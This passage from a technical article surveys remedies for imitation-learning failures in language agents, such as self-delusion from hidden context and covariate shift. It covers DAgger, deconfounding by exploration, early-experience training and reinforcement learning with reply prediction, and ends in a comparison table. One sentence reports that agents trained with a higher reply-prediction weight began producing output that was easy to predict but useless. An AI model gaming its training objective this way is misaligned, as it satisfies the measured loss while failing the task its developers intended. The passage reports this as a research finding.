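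Su and colleagues avoid this by giving the hint to the agent itself. If all or nearly all of its eight attempts at a task fail, another model writes a short instruction, and the agent tries again with the instruction in its prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning then rewards the attempts that succeed, and the uninformed agent never has to match an informed one. When tested without instructions, Qwen3-8B scored 27.4. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more, scoring 16.7 compared with 10.6 after ordinary reinforcement learning. On tasks the untrained model couldn't solve, 78% of the successful attempts with instructions had just one turn that depended heavily on the instruction. The agent could therefore learn from the other turns and use what it learned without help.

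### An environment but no expert

If no expert is available to query, an imitator can learn about the hidden context by exploring. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this. The method needs the expert's logs and access to the environment, but no rewards.

The imitator first acts in the environment while a network learns to summarise the hidden context as a variable z, which helps predict the environment's responses. Because the imitator doesn't know the context, its choice of actions reveals nothing about it. The network therefore learns to infer z from the responses alone:

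P(z | history) ∝ P(z) × ∏ P(next situation | situation, action, z)

This is the intervention update. The researchers then use the network to estimate z for each of the expert's logs, and train a policy to predict the expert's action from the situation and that estimate. When the agent runs, it updates its estimate of z after every response and imitates what the expert would do given that estimate.

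Vuorio and colleagues tested the method on Ortega and colleagues' slot machine, alongside an ordinary imitator with memory trained on an unlimited supply of expert records. The imitator behaved almost exactly like the conditioning model, both when it read the expert's pulls and when it chose its own. This shows that a trained network can acquire the delusion that Ortega and colleagues had calculated. The new method closely matched the intervening model.

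Three control tasks gave similar results. In one, the left and right engines of a lunar lander could be swapped without the imitator's knowledge. In the other two, the imitator received only noisy signals of a robot's target speed or destination. Ordinary cloning did much worse than an imitator that knew the hidden context. DAgger soon approached the informed imitator's performance, and the new method matched DAgger on two tasks and came close on the third. GAIL, which uses reinforcement learning to make an agent's behaviour hard to distinguish from the expert's, did worse than ordinary cloning on two of the three.

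The researchers deliberately made the environments noisy, so that the expert's actions were clearer evidence of the context than the responses were. The results therefore show that the method works when delusion is a serious problem, but not how often it is one. The method also requires the hidden context to stay fixed throughout an episode and to affect responses the imitator can see. Covariate shift remains, because the policy still learns the expert's actions only from situations in the logs.

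A simpler approach is to let the model act, add the results to its training data and retrain it. This corrects its predictions about its own actions, since its attempts include the frogs that are missing from the expert's records. But it doesn't necessarily improve the actions themselves. The model samples actions with the probabilities it already gives them, so learning to predict those samples leaves the probabilities unchanged on average. This may be why retraining in the padlock experiment removed most of the measured delusion but barely improved the success rate.

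Training only on successful attempts changes the predictor's probabilities, but it can also reinforce bad habits. Lauffer and colleagues found that training an agent on its own successful runs could make it much worse. In some of these runs, the agent had read files piece by piece over many turns before solving the task. The researchers removed runs in which the agent took the same action three times in a row or issued at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands.

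### Trying alternatives to the expert's actions

An expert's log records what followed each action the expert took, but not what would have followed other actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collect these missing outcomes in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*. In each situation from the log, their model proposes several different actions, and a program carries out each one and saves the response.

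They use these responses in two ways. In *implicit world modelling*, the model learns to predict the responses before it learns to predict the expert's actions. In *self-reflection*, the model compares the results of the expert's action and its own, and writes an explanation of why the expert's was better. It then learns to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action.

Both methods outperformed cloning on all eight benchmarks with each of three models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters. Implicit world modelling raised the smallest model's success rate on a shopping task from 41.8% to 60.2%. Self-reflection raised the largest model's success rate on travel planning from 17.2% to 32.2%. The smallest gains, 0.6 to 3.3 points, were on questions that required a search engine.

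Seeing the results of alternative actions mattered more than writing explanations. The largest model's success rate on the shopping task fell from 47.3% to 25.0% when it learned from explanations written without trying any alternatives, but rose from 47.3% to 58.2% when the explanations were based on actual results.

This method doesn't need a reward, but it needs an environment that can return to each recorded situation, which a live website may not allow. It gives the model examples of different actions in the same situation, as CureWM did for robots. But the history before each trial still consists of the expert's actions, so the model gets no practice interpreting a long series of its own actions. If the expert relied on hidden context, the visible results may not show why the expert chose an action.

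### Learning from rewards and replies

Reinforcement learning requires an environment and a reward. It can correct self-delusion without an explicit rule about interventions if the delusion lowers the agent's reward. It can also teach the agent to read the note about the boxes. If the agent ever reads it, its success rate can rise from 50% to 100%, and training will reinforce the habit.

However, each attempt may teach the model very little. GRPO, a common method for training language models, compares several attempts at a task and makes the better ones more likely. If every attempt fails, GRPO has no better attempt to reinforce. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper on agents that use a computer terminal, describes this problem. Qwen3-8B often solved its training tasks in fewer than 15% of attempts, but even failed attempts contained error messages,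 file contents and other replies from the terminal.

ECHO also trains the agent to predict these replies:

total loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ × loss for predicting replies

The weight λ was 0.05. The extra loss needs no additional attempts, because the replies are already part of the agent's history. Ortega and colleagues had suggested a similar extra loss for counterfactual teaching.

The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded on TerminalBench-2.0, a test of terminal use.

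| Starting model | Before training | Reinforcement learning | With reply prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.57 | 2.70 | 5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B after cloning about 15,000 expert runs | 5.62 | 7.64 | 7.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.27 | 5.17 | 10.79 |

The test has only 89 tasks, so the gains from reply prediction are about two tasks for the 8-billion-parameter model and five for the 14-billion-parameter model. The evidence that ECHO improves prediction is clearer. On runs by a stronger model, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning were barely better at predicting the terminal's replies than before training, while agents trained with ECHO were considerably better. An agent can therefore get better at a task without learning much more about what its commands do.

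In another experiment, Shrivastava and colleagues switched off the reward and continued training a model on reply prediction alone. At the best checkpoint for each set of tasks, its success rate rose by 10 percentage points on writing Python scripts but fell by 3.9 points on a broader set of terminal tasks. They suggest this is because Python errors point more directly to the next step. When they set λ to 0.2 in the main method, some agents began producing output that was easy to predict but useless.

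Unpredictable replies can also interfere with training. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, replace the usual loss, −log p, with 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. For a random product code with p = 0.01, this makes the gradient about 100 times smaller. They also train reply prediction only on actions the model was unsure about, and reduce its weight as rewards rise. With GRPO, their method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 60.6% to 68.6% on shopping and from 70.0% to 77.9% on simulated household tasks. On question answering with search, a 3-billion-parameter model improved only from 43.9% to 44.8%.

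The AI company Prime Intellect had mixed results with reply prediction in *True Agents Model the World* (2026). It trained GLM-4.5-Air to write code in Forth, a little-used programming language. When reply prediction had a weight of 0.05, performance started to collapse after about 50 training steps. With a weight of 0.005, the model did better on new Forth problems than one trained by reinforcement learning alone, until its scores dropped at around step 500. By then it had seen each training problem nearly ten times, so it may have overfitted. A smaller model trained on web searches showed signs of overfitting after about one pass through its data.

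These findings may help explain why Singhal and colleagues found that training an agent to predict tool replies made it worse. Shrivastava and colleagues gave the replies much less weight and used replies to the agent's own commands. None of these experiments shows whether predicting replies changes how much an agent treats its earlier guesses as evidence.

### What the log alone can do

Masking, gaze data and pessimism need no further interaction, but they address other problems. Reasoning before answering can prevent self-conditioning, but this doesn't show that it corrects beliefs about hidden context.

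Marking which actions are the model's own doesn't teach it the right update either. If a developer labels all actions in the log "expert" and all actions the model takes in deployment "self", the training data contains no "self" actions, so it doesn't determine what the model will infer from one. Relabelling some of the expert's actions as "self" fails for the same reason as chat labels on text by well-informed writers, and the slot machine model would still predict 27% instead of 14%.

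Assumptions about the hidden context can make up for what the logs lack. Vuorio and colleagues prove that logs are enough if the context stays fixed throughout each record and influences the actions but is not influenced by them. The proof also requires infinitely many records, each infinitely long and including every action in every situation infinitely often.

Each record i then reveals both how its environment responds and how its expert acts. A new agent can give each record a weight based on how well that record's environment predicts the responses the agent has received:

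wᵢ ∝ ∏ Pᵢ(next situation | situation, action)

It then chooses actions in the same proportions as the recorded experts, averaged using these weights. In the slot machine example, these weights match the intervening model's beliefs.

This works only because the slot machine expert sometimes pulls the wrong arm. In the two-box game, the expert never opens the wrong box, so the records can't show what is inside it. The assumption about cause and effect also matters because it rules out the host who puts the prize in whichever box the player picks. Text from the web falls far short of these conditions, since the knowledge of the people who write it can change as they write and no document shows every possible action.

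### Comparison of the remedies

All the remedies in this table start with logs or a model trained on them.

| Remedy | Extra requirement | Failure removed | Failure left |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | An environment and an expert who answers questions | Covariate shift, if the expert can recover from mistakes | Self-delusion, if the expert lacks the hidden context |
| Counterfactual teaching | An environment and an expert who knows the hidden context | Self-delusion | Failure to look for information the expert already has |
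| On-policy distillation | An environment and a teacher's token probabilities | Covariate shift | The teacher's own errors, including self-delusion |
| Inferring the context by exploration | An environment whose responses reveal the context | Self-delusion | Covariate shift |
| Retraining on the model's own outcomes | An environment | Wrong predictions about its own actions | Poor choice of actions |
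| Trying alternatives to the expert's actions | An environment that can return to recorded situations | Ignorance of what other actions do | Misreading a long history of its own actions |
| Reinforcement learning | An environment and a reward | Errors that reduce the reward | Useful actions the agent never tries |
| Reinforcement learning with reply prediction | An environment and a reward | Poor prediction of replies | Overfitting or collapse if replies get too much weight |
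| Masking an input | Knowledge of which input is misleading | Causal confusion from that input | Self-delusion |
| Pessimism | Recorded rewards | Overrating of rare actions | Misleading results for common actions |
| Modelling the context from logs alone | Strong assumptions and varied expert behaviour | Self-delusion, if the assumptions hold | Covariate shift, if the logs don't cover every situation |
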